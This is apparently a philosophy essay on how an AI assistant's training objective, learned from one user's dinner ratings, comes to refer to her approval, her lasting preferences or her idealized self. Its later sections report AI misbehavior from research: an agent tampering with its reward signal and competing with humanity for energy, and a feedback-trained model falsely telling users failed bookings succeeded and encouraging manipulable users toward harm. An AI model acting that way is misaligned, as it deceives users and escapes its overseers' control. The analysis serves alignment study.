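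Miller explains "as a *Q*" with counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. If the word refers to kangaroos, then an animal that was a kangaroo but somehow not a marsupial would still have taught the speaker to recognize kangaroos. The speaker doesn't need to know any of this. Miller points out that children who know fewer than a hundred words learn to react differently to dogs and cats.

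Jutronić objects that the speaker still has to think of the animal as a kangaroo and not as a marsupial. That seems unfair to Miller, who argues that the ability the speaker ends up with determines which kind she refers to, whatever she was thinking. Two of Jutronić's other objections are stronger. One is that people can refer to things they can't recognize, as most speakers do with elms. The other is that the counterfactual about kangaroos has a parallel for marsupials, since an animal that was a marsupial but not a kangaroo would have taught the speaker to recognize marsupials. Both counterfactuals can be true of an animal that is a kangaroo and a marsupial.

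Miller's treatment of individuals has a similar weakness. He holds that someone who meets George acquires a disposition to think "George" when confronted with George, and not when confronted with a time-slice of him. But anyone confronted with George is also confronted with a time-slice of him.

### The property that explains the others

Reinikainen agrees with Miller that the sample determines which kind a term refers to, but he drops the requirement that the speaker be able to recognize members of that kind. Someone who has seen only very hairy cats may fail to recognize a hairless one, though it is still a cat. His alternative uses an idea from *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory* (Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau, 2020). A super-explanatory property of a kind explains many of the kind's other properties and why they occur together. For example, the molecular structure of water explains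 its boiling point, its freezing point and its power as a solvent.

When a speaker points at a cat and introduces the word "cat", she perceives whiskers, predatory behavior and perhaps cuteness. The animal's underlying nature (its genetic material and evolutionary history) and the environment it grew up in explain all three. These features don't explain the underlying nature, since a tiger cub has whiskers and is cute without being a cat. Reinikainen concludes that the word refers to the kind with that nature.

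An anonymous reviewer objected that being a mammal is also super-explanatory, though for other properties. Reinikainen answers that only the properties the speaker readily perceives count, and being a mammal explains fewer of those than being a cat does. To ground the word "animal" causally, the speaker would have to see several different species. He admits that his account doesn't explain why "cat" refers to the kind rather than to a temporal slice of it.

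Reinikainen's answer to the reviewer rules out broader kinds but has trouble with narrower ones. If the cat is a Siamese, being a Siamese explains everything about it that being a cat explains, and also its blue eyes. Both properties then explain the vast majority of what the speaker sees, which is all he requires. He leaves the possibility of several super-explanatory properties for further study.

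Iikawa and Sasaki, in *Temporal Externalist Descriptivism on Natural Kind Terms*, raise a related worry about all theories on which essences fix reference. A tiger would have one essence as a tiger and another as a mammal, so such theories need a single hierarchy of kinds and a speaker who intends a particular level of it. The sciences don't seem to supply that hierarchy, since Newtonian fluids, for example, appear in the classifications of both physics and chemistry.

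### Many causes and one referent

Deutsch gives no definition of causal relevance, so Papic takes one from the literature he cites. Suppose an event *c* causes an event *e*, *c* has the property *F*, and *e* has the property *G*. Then:

- *F* is relevant if *e* would not have been *G* had *c* not been *F*.
- *F* is irrelevant if *e* would still have been *G* had *c* not been *F*.

The liquid's heat was relevant because a cold liquid would not have broken the beaker, but its acidity was not, since a hot liquid without acid would have broken it too. This counterfactual test fails when each of two causes is sufficient alone, as when two snipers hit one target together, but namings rarely involve such causes.

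Papic objects that too many properties pass the test. Thinner glass heats more evenly and might have survived, so the thickness of the glass was relevant too. This is not a problem for beakers, because a breakage doesn't need to have exactly one cause. A basketball bounces because of both its shape and its density. But "elephant" has a determinate referent only if it refers to a single property, and many properties of Adam's elephant pass the test. Adam would not have named a microscopic elephant, or one on the other side of the globe, yet the word doesn't mean "large" or "nearby".

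Adam's intentions also pass, because he would have named nothing if he had only wanted to hunt. They can determine whether the animal's being an elephant passes. If he had planned to give the name "elephant" to the next animal he saw, being an elephant would not pass, because he would have given a mouse the same name. Papic suggests that once intentions are among the causes, it is tempting to let their content fix the reference, which would mean giving up the purely causal theory.

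A defender might reply that people distinguish the cause of an event from its background conditions. A falling candle causes a house fire, while the oxygen in the room is only a condition. Papic answers that this distinction depends on the interests of whoever is explaining the fire, so it can't provide an objective fact about reference.

Her objection to the counterfactual test is convincing, but a stricter notion of relevance might do better. She repeats the objection in her later doctoral thesis. Reinikainen touches on the difficulty in a footnote to his paper, published the same spring as her reply. He grants that the speaker's wish to name something is among the causes of a naming, but says the cause that matters is the one "qua which" the reference is fixed. This assumes a way to single out the right cause, which is what Papic asked for.

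### Would Ana still have tapped five?

Papic's test can also be applied to Ana's rating of the soup. The effect is her tap on the screen, and the property to explain is that the tap was a five. A whole person and a brain are things, not properties, so the test has to change some state they are in.

| Candidate | Suppose instead that ... | Still a five? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole person | Ana had a stomach bug and couldn't face food | No |
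| Brain | the circuits that respond to food had been quiet | No |
| Momentary approval | the soup hadn't appealed to her when she read the proposal | No |
| Stable preferences | she had disliked lentils since childhood | No |
| Idealized self | the lentils were contaminated and nobody knew, so a fully informed Ana would have refused them | Yes |

The first four candidates pass. They don't compete with one another, because they are at different points in a single process. Her lasting taste for lentils made the soup appeal to her, this happened in her brain, and her brain is part of the organism that held the phone.

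The idealized self fails the test, which has to keep the actual Ana as she is while changing what the hypothetical Ana would choose. The case of the contaminated lentils does this, and the rating stays at five. If the actual Ana were allowed to change too, the idealized self could seem to pass, because if she hated lentils, Ana would probably hate them too and would have given the soup a lower score. That may be true, but only because both depend on Ana's actual tastes, just as a falling barometer and the storm that follows both result from low pressure.

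Ana's idealized self has never read a proposal or touched a screen, and she has no effect on the assistant. When Ana thinks carefully before rating a proposal, her thinking affects the score, but the cause is the reflection she actually carried out, with the information she actually had. So on a purely causal theory of reference, the assistant's objective can't refer to her idealized self. People can refer to things that have had no effect on them, such as the first child born next century, but they do it with a description.

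Bodily health partly fails as a candidate because facts about Ana's body affect her ratings only when they affect how she feels or what she believes. Her undiagnosed wheat intolerance, for example, may have no influence on how she rates a plate of noodles she hasn't eaten yet.

The test also lets in things that nobody proposed as targets, such as the movement of her finger and the wording of the proposal. One could tighten it by requiring that the rating change whenever the candidate changes, and only then. The brain would then fail, because Ana could forget a phone number and still tap five. Stable preferences would fail too, because her wish to live by the sea could fade without changing the rating. Momentary approval nearly passes, but her finger might slip. The only candidate that always changes with the recorded rating is the number in the developers' database. The tightened test therefore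 picks out a single target, but almost no designer would want it.

### What the assistant learns, and what explains the ratings

Miller's account might favor approval more directly. He asks what ability the sample produced, and training on Ana's ratings produces an ability to tell which proposals she will rate highly. Suppose that in the training data she gave the salty noodles a five on many Fridays. The assistant learns to predict a five for noodles on Fridays, regardless of what she has wanted for years for her blood pressure. It can reliably recognize proposals she is about to approve of, so by Miller's criterion its objective is about her approval.

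This works only if the data include enough evenings like those Fridays. If every evening were like the one with the soup, a single ability would pick out both what Ana approves of and what she has long preferred, just as one ability picks out both kangaroos and tourist attractions. Miller's counterfactuals wouldn't separate the two, because the assistant would have learned to predict either one if the ratings had followed it alone.

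Tying reference to an ability also leaves too little room for mistakes. Papic's thesis, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, discusses a neurological version of this idea that Maddy proposed in 1984. In its simplest form, "horse" would refer to whatever activates the group of neurons that horses normally activate. A distant cow can activate them too, so it would count as a horse. Maddy saw the problem and changed the proposal. Similarly, if the assistant's objective were about whatever it had learned to recognize, ordering noodles on a Friday could never show that it had misunderstood its target.

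A system can also predict something without aiming to bring it about, just as a weather forecaster can predict rain without wanting it. An assistant could in principle use its predictions of Ana's ratings as evidence about her preferences, and aim to satisfy those preferences.

Reinikainen's criterion gives a different result. He meant it for observable natural kinds, so applying it to one woman's preferences stretches it, but it is still sensible to ask what explains the vast majority of her ratings. Suppose Ana rates one dinner every evening for ten weeks. Cravings might explain the ten Friday ratings, and her stable preferences the other sixty. Her stable preferences would then explain about 86 percent of the ratings, which could reasonably count as the vast majority.

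On this criterion, stable preferences clearly do better than approval. Her approval accounts for all seventy in a sense, since each high rating followed from her liking the proposal. But each instance of liking explains only its own rating, not why soup, pasta and fish all do well on weekdays. Her stable preferences explain that pattern, just as being a cat explains why whiskers and hunting go together. They also explain much of her approval, whereas a single moment of approval explains little about preferences she has had for years.

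But they don't clearly explain more than Ana's brain does. The state of her brain explains the Friday ratings as well as the others, and it helps explain why she has these preferences at all. The whole organism explains still more if her cravings depend on her sleep or blood sugar. If we keep looking for the deepest explanation, we move from standards to the things that have them, and once we settle on the organism, the assistant again has no way to rank two dinners.

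Miller's criterion therefore picks out approval, and Reinikainen's picks out stable preferences or something beneath them, even though both start from the same causal facts about Ana and her phone. Choosing between the criteria requires a further reason, most obviously one about what the ratings are for or what the developers had in mind.

### Accepting the tie

A defender of the causal theory could accept that the objective refers partly to each of several candidates. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's word "mass" referred in this way. Physicists now distinguish relativistic mass, which grows as an object speeds up, from proper mass, which does not. According to Iikawa and Sasaki, Field concluded that nothing determined which of the two Newton meant.

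Partial reference caused Newton no problems because the two quantities are almost equal at the speeds he dealt with. Ana's approval and her stable preferences also nearly match on most evenings, but on Fridays they differ, and the assistant still has to order something. Its objective may partially refer to both, but that doesn't imply that either the noodles or the pasta would be the right order.

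### Are some candidates more natural than others?

David Lewis proposed a way to break such ties. Chalmers explains in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* that Lewis was responding to Putnam, who argued that if words only have to refer to things that make the speaker's theory true, countless strange assignments of things to words will qualify. Lewis added that the referents should also be relatively natural. Perfectly natural things are the fundamental entities of physics, and other things are more natural the more easily they can be defined in terms of those. "Gold" then refers to the element rather than to a category that includes both the element and fool's gold. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism because it treats natural things as if they attract words.

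Appealing to naturalness goes beyond the causal link. Lewis thought that causation matters to reference only when it is part of what speakers believe about the thing they are naming. Maddy, though, combined naturalness with a causal theory, and held that a cat is a more natural cause of our perceptions than an attached part of a cat. Papic objects that if a name always refers to the most natural thing present, it is hard to explain how anyone names anything else. For example, climbers trying to name a single ridge would name the mountain instead.

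Chalmers asks whether naturalness can make a word refer to something other than what speakers would pick after learning all the relevant facts and thinking carefully. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle on the map, and nearly everyone would be wrong about where Europe ends. If it can't, its influence probably comes from what speakers expect. They expect "mass" to refer to something natural, but expect this less of "weight" and hardly at all of "Canberra". Chalmers therefore suspects that naturalness mostly works as part of the description people associate with a word. He allows it a limited independent role when a speaker's dispositions are irrational or don't settle what the word refers to.

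Ana's ratings may not settle which candidate the objective refers to, but naturalness could favor some over others. By Lewis's measure, the organism and the brain probably do best, because both are physical things that biologists can describe fairly directly. "The part of Ana that thinks" would do worse because its boundary is so unclear. Approval and stable preferences are psychological states, and defining either in physical terms would take a very long description. The idealized self comes last, since defining her requires everything needed to define preferences, plus an account of better information and better reasoning.

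The two leading candidates are both bearers, so the assistant still can't work out what to order from this ranking. If we also used naturalness to choose the standard, approval might rank above stable preferences, because the definition of a lasting disposition has to cover many occasions. But blood pressure would rank above both, because it is a physical quantity that a cheap device can measure. An assistant that aimed at it would serve Ana fish and rice on Friday for a reason that had nothing to do with anything she had rated.

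A defender of Lewis could use a more generous measure and count a property as natural if some successful science needs it. A psychologist might then favor stable preferences, which support predictions over years, while a physician would favor bodily health and a neuroscientist brain states. Ana's developers would have to choose among these sciences before they could use naturalness to pick one aspect of a person.

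## Can the purpose of a signal pick one of them?

Ana's developers collect her ratings to make the assistant serve her better. A purely causal theory leaves out that purpose. On a rival view called teleosemantics, a representation is about whatever it has the function of responding to. The function of Ana's ratings might therefore pick out one aspect of her even though their causes did not.

Something can have a function that nobody intended. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, most teleosemantic theories define a trait's function as the effect that explains why natural selection favored it. For example, salivary glands have the function of secreting saliva because natural selection favored them for doing so.

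### The frog and the fly

When something small and dark moves past a frog, cells in its visual system fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. It usually catches a fly, but it will also snap at a pellet. If the firing were about whatever caused it, the frog could never be mistaken. The simplest form of Maddy's account of "horse" had the same problem. An account based on functions allows for mistakes, because a thing can fail to perform its function. If the cells' function is to respond to flies, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

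Teleosemanticists disagree about whether the firing represents flies, as Martinez explains in a review of Neander's 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*. Ruth Millikan looks at how the frog uses the firing. It sets off the tongue, which helped ancestral frogs because what they caught was nutritious, so she takes the firing to mean roughly that there is food. Neander looks at how the firing comes about. The visual system responds to a thing's being small, dark and moving, not to its being a bug, so she takes the firing to mean that something small, dark and moving is there. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no perceptual mistake, though it gets nothing to eat.

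Her definition, slightly simplified, is that a perceptual state *R* represents *C* if and only if the perceptual system has the function of producing *R* in response to *C* because it is *C*.

### Devitt and Sterelny's rabbit

In the 1999 edition of their book, Devitt and Sterelny suggested using functions to repair the causal theory of names and kind terms. Suppose someone introduces the word "rabbit" while looking at a rabbit. They proposed that her perceptual state has the function of representing rabbits, so she grounds the word in rabbits and not in mammals or vertebrates. They meant this to supplement the causal theory, since later speakers would still borrow the word through a causal chain. Jutronić considers their proposal the most promising approach to the qua problem.

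Sterelny had worked out a similar idea for color in 1990. The light that reaches a child's eye from a red ball changes between noon and dusk, but her visual system compensates, and she still sees a red ball. Sterelny inferred that color vision has the function of representing the lasting color of surfaces. A child's concept of red is therefore about that color, not the passing shade or the intensity of the light.

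The proposal seems less secure for rabbits. People can name an animal that none of their ancestors ever met, so evolution can't have given them a perceptual state for each species. Sterelny partly allowed for this. He thought that vision supplies only a rough pattern for an animal such as a tiger, and that a concept of tigers also needs a causal link to actual tigers, because some tigers don't fit the pattern and some other things might. Such a pattern could explain why a word refers to an animal and not to the light it reflects, but it is less clear that it could separate rabbits from hares.

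### Neander's rule for a causal chain

Functions may be more useful for determining depth, meaning which link in a causal chain a representation is about. When someone sees a cow, her visual system responds to both the cow and the light it reflects. Neander's rule is that a representation refers to the item that the system has the function of responding to by responding to nearer items in the chain. The visual system responds to light as a way of responding to cows, and not the reverse, so the perception is of a cow.

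Without some such rule, the nearest link tends to win. Martinez points to a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. If *C* affects *R* only by affecting *Q*, then

I(C; R) ≤ I(Q; R),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Martinez uses this against Neander, because it means that a toad's neurons carry at least as much information about the light on its retina as about the bug. Likewise, if Ana's stable preferences affect her ratings only by way of her approval, the ratings reveal at least as much about her approval as about her preferences. Anyone who wants the ratings to be about her preferences needs a reason other than the amount of information.

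The developers' purpose seems to pick one of them. They look at the stored number to learn how Ana rated a dinner, at the rating to learn whether she approved, and at her approval to learn what she wants. Each is a means of learning about the next, so Neander's rule favors her stable preferences over her momentary approval. The purpose also determines where the chain ends. Ana may like lentils because her grandmother cooked them, but the developers aren't using her ratings to learn about her grandmother.

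This application of the rule has two weak points. Neander ranks the links of a single chain, but Ana's approval comes from both her Friday cravings and her stable preferences. The rule also doesn't choose between these two, since both lie deeper than approval, and only the developers' purpose gives a reason to pick the preferences.

The rule also applies only to candidates that already satisfy Neander's main definition, and stable preferences may not. A craving and a settled preference can produce the same rating of five, just as a pellet and a fly can produce the same firing in the frog. By Neander's reasoning about the frog, the rating would then be about what the two cases share, which is that Ana liked the proposal. A single tap that evening includes no correction for cravings. The developers could add one by asking for a second rating the next morning and giving it more weight, much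 as the visual system compensates for dusk.

### What seventy ratings select for

Functions could come from training as well as from the developers' purpose. Like natural selection, training keeps some internal states and weakens others according to their results, regardless of why anyone collected the data.

Suppose that training on Ana's ten weeks of dinners could favor either of two internal states. One predicts what will appeal to her that evening, and the other predicts what suits the preferences she has had for years. On sixty evenings, both lead the assistant to propose a dinner that she rates five. On the ten Fridays, the first leads it to propose noodles, which she rates five, and the second leads it to propose low-salt pasta, which she rates three. The first state earns 350 points and the second earns 330, so a procedure that selects only for high ratings will favor the first state,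 which predicts her approval.

This reverses means and ends. The developers use Ana's approval to learn her preferences, whereas the training procedure would keep a state that carried information about her preferences only to the extent that the information helped to win her approval. The comparison stretches Neander's rule, since the assistant predicts Ana's approval rather than perceiving it, but the two possible sources of function clearly point to different targets.

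They also differ on what counts as a mistake. If the developers' purpose determines the function, an assistant that orders noodles because Ana craves them has malfunctioned. If training determines it, that assistant is working as it should, and it would make a mistake if it ordered noodles on a Friday when she had stopped liking them.

### The case for the designers' purpose

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, argues against using training history to determine an AI system's function. AI systems are artifacts, made and used for people's own ends. The abstract proposes that a system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if it was trained only to predict the next word.

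One difficulty is that nobody designed the internal states of a trained network. The abstract cites Hurshman (2024), who argues that the parts of opaque networks therefore lack functions that derive from intentions. Its counterexample is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but according to the abstract, forming them was still the minerals' function because that was how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete. Similarly, a state inside Ana's assistant could get its function from how it helps the assistant serve her, even if the developers don't know about it.

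That is a good answer to Hurshman, but the minerals really did form plates, whereas Ana's assistant may contain no state that tracks her stable preferences as distinct from her approval. The state that training favored helps serve her on sixty evenings, and on those evenings it tracks both. A defender can say that it helps *because* it tracks her preferences, since the system's purpose is to serve her. That works only if "serving Ana" means satisfying her stable preferences, and the developers may never have asked whether it does. The definition also mentions users, but Ana is a user, and on Fridays she uses the assistant to get noodles.

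The abstract mainly argues that deployment functions suit interpretability researchers, who usually want to know how a network's parts contribute to the tasks people now use it for. But it also lists predicting failures among these researchers' aims. To predict what the assistant will order on a Friday, it helps more to know which states training strengthened than what the developers hoped for.

### The case for the selection process

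Selection also has the theoretical advantage of not presupposing anyone's intentions. Devitt and Sterelny's worry about the namer who intends to name the whole cat also applies to developers who intend to serve Ana's stable preferences. The worry has less force here, because someone explaining an AI system can reasonably take human thought for granted. But it still means the developers' purpose can't be more definite than their own idea of what they want for Ana.

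Each account seems right about a different sort of objective. The developers' purpose is a good guide to the objective they wrote down, and it gives them grounds for calling the Friday noodles a fault. The selection process is a better guide to the goal the assistant acquired in training, because it shaped the states that choose the dinner. If so, the assistant could have one objective about Ana's stable preferences and another about her momentary approval, each with a legitimate function.

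### Does training create functions at all?

Philosophers developed teleosemantics for living things, and they disagree about whether it applies to language models. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that it does. On this account, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing through some causal connection, and if evolution or learning selected it for carrying that information.

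Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text were in contact with the world. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with the way people learn about quarks from books and diagrams. For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model more helpful and accurate. When developers reward accurate answers, the model's success depends on how the world is. Training then keeps the internal states that help the model answer accurately, because of the information those states carry. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about training on text prediction alone. Their best example is a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game and develops internal states that track the position on the board.

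Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is a form of selection but argues that it selects for text that satisfies human raters. A frog with a bad fly detector goes hungry, so the animal that represents the fly also suffers from its own mistakes. Human raters judge a language model's answers by comparing them with their own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model is connected to the world only through the raters.

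He illustrates this with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. They soon use words like "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. This example doesn't distinguish language models from frogs, because a frog moved to a pond full of floating pellets would also keep snapping, since its detector evolved somewhere else.

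The point about borrowing is stronger, at least on whether a model's states are about something like fire, which the model knows only through people. Ana's case is different because she is both the rater and the person the objective is supposed to be about. The assistant doesn't need to borrow a connection to her approval, because her approval helps cause the number. Cojocariu would still deny that the assistant's states refer to her approval, because he thinks reference depends on an organism's own experience of the world. Even so, "text that satisfies raters" comes very close to describing momentary approval.

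*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, another conference abstract, takes a position between the two. It argues that before fine-tuning, a model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward the beliefs people express in text and annotations. Ana's ratings are such annotations, so on this view, too, the assistant's states would concern her judgments of the dinners more directly than what the dinners do for her.

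Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that the content of a model's states may match no human concept, because models have such unusual training histories. Ana's assistant might track some mixture of ingredients, phrasing and time of day that happens to predict a five. If that mixture were its target, its objective would be about neither her approval nor her preferences.

### Perception and thought

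Neander restricts her theory to the representations that perception produces before any concepts are involved, such as a visual state that registers the orientation of an edge. It doesn't cover thoughts, beliefs or desires, and she did not offer it as an account of objectives like these. She uses the term "ramping-up problem" for the task of getting from a theory of simple perception to one of sophisticated human thought. Sterelny, who was sympathetic to the approach, wrote in 1990 that extending it to human beliefs and desires "faces the most appalling difficulties". Jutronić is more hopeful, and sees Neander's work as a basis for explaining concepts.

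When Ana's developers meet her, they see and hear her, and human perception may well have the function of representing people as wholes. That would help explain why their name for her refers to all of her and not to her voice, a question Sterelny raised about Mick Jagger. But no human sense has the function of detecting a preference that someone has kept for years, which is not perceptible in the way a small dark moving thing is. The developers have to infer Ana's preference from what she says and does, using a concept of preference that Neander's theory does not explain.

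## Which of them does training on human feedback favour?

Collecting more ratings usually makes an inference about Ana's preferences more reliable, but it doesn't help when two hypotheses predict the same ratings.

### What five hundred ratings can settle

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyze an idealized agent that learns its goal from its observations. People send it a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this conclusion, so the agent can never tell whether people were satisfied by the sending of the reward or by what the reward was meant to indicate.

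Suppose Ana has rated 500 dinners, and the assistant is considering two hypotheses about its reward. On the world hypothesis, it gets a high reward when a dinner has gone well for Ana. On the signal hypothesis, it gets a high reward when the database contains a high number. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the ratings = odds before × P(ratings | world) / P(ratings | signal).

Say the assistant starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the world hypothesis. Every dinner that went well got a high rating and every dinner that went badly got a low one, so each rating is equally probable under both hypotheses. If that probability is 0.8 each time, both hypotheses give all 500 ratings together a probability of 0.8⁵⁰⁰. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1, and another 5,000 ratings of the same kind wouldn't change them.

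One recording error would change the odds. Suppose Ana hates a curry and taps one, but a software fault stores a five, so the assistant receives the reward for a five. Say that reward had a probability of 1 percent under the world hypothesis and 99 percent under the signal hypothesis. The odds are now 9 × 1 to 1 × 99, or 1 to 11. The probability of the world hypothesis has fallen from 90 percent to about 8 percent.

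An agent might create such a case on purpose. In an article on the news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent reads the number through a camera and tries to maximize it. Its past rewards match both the number on the box and the number in the camera's image. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on it tries to control the camera's image. Cohen and Hutter believe that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with humanity for all usable energy to protect the camera.

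No experiment of this type could favour the box, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. Whenever the box and the camera image differ, the reward matches the image.

The argument assumes that the agent finds both hypotheses plausible at the start and can test them without risking much reward. If it were certain of the world hypothesis, it would dismiss the stored five as a fault. The argument also assumes that the agent's goal is whatever its reward tracks. An assistant that already wanted Ana to have good dinners, and used her ratings only as evidence about them, would learn from the same fault that the database is unreliable. But it would have had to get that goal from something other than the ratings.

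Ratings can, however, provide evidence about the choice between momentary approval and stable preferences. In the ten weeks of dinners described earlier, Ana gave the salty noodles a five on ten Fridays. Suppose each five has a probability of 0.9 if her ratings follow her momentary approval and 0.1 if they follow her stable preferences. Each five then multiplies the odds in favor of approval by 9, so all ten multiply them by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The other sixty ratings don't change the odds because they are equally likely either way.

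Someone could rescue the second hypothesis by adding that Ana's ratings follow her stable preferences except when a craving distorts them. The amended hypothesis predicts the Friday fives as well as the first does, so the two are tied again.

### What Ana wants and how she chooses

The amended hypothesis has two parts, one about what Ana wants and one about how her wants lead to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer can separate these two parts by watching what a person does. They represent what the person wants by a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each situation. They represent the way she chooses by a planner *p*, which takes a reward function and produces a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation. If her actual policy is π, a planner and a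 reward function fit her behavior when

p(R) = π.

Even if the observer already knows the whole policy π, so that further observation can't help, every reward function fits, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces π regardless.

They then describe several pairs that fit equally well. In Ana's case, the pairs would look like this:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
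| What she has wanted for years (*R*) | She mostly acts on it but gives in to cravings (*p*) |
| Whatever she picks, at the moment she picks it | She always picks what she wants most at that moment |
| Nothing, since all dinners are equal to her | She follows a fixed routine whatever she wants |
| To avoid whatever she picks | She always picks what she wants least at that moment |
| The opposite of what she has wanted for years (−*R*) | She chooses as if her wants were reversed, then gives in to cravings (−*p*) |

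All five rows predict pasta during the week and noodles on Friday. The last row does so because its two reversals cancel out. By definition, the planner −*p* does with −*R* what *p* does with *R*.

The last three rows are absurd, but a preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any pair that fits yields the policy in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three middle rows consists of the policy plus a few instructions, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be. The last row adds two minus signs to the first, so those two are almost equally simple.

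They also conjecture that the first row is more complex than the middle three, because it has to specify when and how far Ana departs from what she wants. They argue for this informally, for instance by pointing out that people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently and that one person may change her mind about which choice is rational. Their measure also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the first row had the shortest program. To exclude such languages, they consider only those in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take little code, which seems a fair restriction.

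The second row is close to the standard of momentary approval, because it counts each choice, cravings included, as what Ana wanted. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours approval over stable preferences. But it also favours the view that Ana wants nothing at all, so it is a weak argument for approval.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, and that behavior alone can't supply these. They still see some hope, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions. One such assumption could be that a craving Ana regrets the next morning doesn't count as something she wants. This would separate the first row from the second, but the developers would have to take it from their own understanding of people, since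 her ratings don't contain it.

### Do people approve of things that serve them badly?

Developers could tolerate these ties if people rarely approved of things that failed by other standards. There is now some evidence on how often people approve of such things.

Some evidence comes from studies of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to flatter its users and agree with them. In two of the studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people got advice about a conflict with someone else from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. Those with the sycophantic model rated its responses as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also significantly less willing to try to repair the conflict. An exploratory analysis suggests this was partly because the sycophantic model was significantly less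 likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

Ana's quarrel with her brother is a conflict of this kind. If the assistant told her that he was entirely to blame, she might give it a five and become less likely to have dinner at his flat, even though that dinner is what she would most want if she thought it over. But these studies measured willingness to repair a conflict, and some conflicts aren't worth repairing. The results therefore show that approval can diverge from a result most people would call good, but not that it diverged from what the participants themselves wanted in the long run.

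Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use a standard closer to stable preferences. They ask whether conversations with an AI system could lead people to act against their own values, by which they mean principles that guide a person across many situations. They also look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user leaves moral judgments to the system. They studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarize them in groups.

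The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. Severe potential was rare. Its most common type, the potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate potential was more common and varied by topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

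They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018 percent of conversations, or roughly one in 5,500, users appeared to have acted against their values. Many had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true figure is probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

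Sharma and colleagues studied how users rated such conversations in a separate dataset, which covered late 2024 to late 2025 and included only conversations with user feedback. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. If developers trained a system on those ratings alone, they would more often reward the kind of conversation that the researchers consider risky.

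This is better evidence than the sycophancy studies provide that approval and lasting values diverge, because the ratings came from ordinary use. But a conversation with the potential for harm may not have caused any, and the users who expressed regret were in the other data set, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone approved of a message and later regretted it. The classifier's accuracy is also hard to judge. Over 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels, and a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

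The researchers themselves raise another explanation, that people may have a robust desire to defer. Ana might have preferred for years to have someone else write her difficult letters. Her thumbs-up for a drafted letter would then fit her stable preferences as well as her approval.

Users with distorted beliefs are a harder case. The researchers found people who had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed them. Asking Ana for a second rating the next morning might reveal that she regrets a craving, but it wouldn't help if she were still confident in a false belief. The conversation would count as a failure only by a standard that corrects her beliefs, such as the judgment of her idealized self.

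### What happens when developers train on approval

Even if some people approve of things that serve them badly, training could in principle average out their ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this in a simulation. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained language model, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. They used four kinds of conversation and about 128,000 different starting points.

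In one kind, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user sees only the chat and tends to give negative feedback if the model mentions the error. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. The user wants a ticket and gives a thumbs-up because she believes she has one. Her approval doesn't match her preference because she doesn't know the booking failed, just as Ana doesn't know about her wheat intolerance.

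In another kind of conversation, users tell a chatbot therapist that they are tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers called users "gameable" if they gave positive feedback when the model encouraged them. The rest preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character. It encouraged those users and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice.

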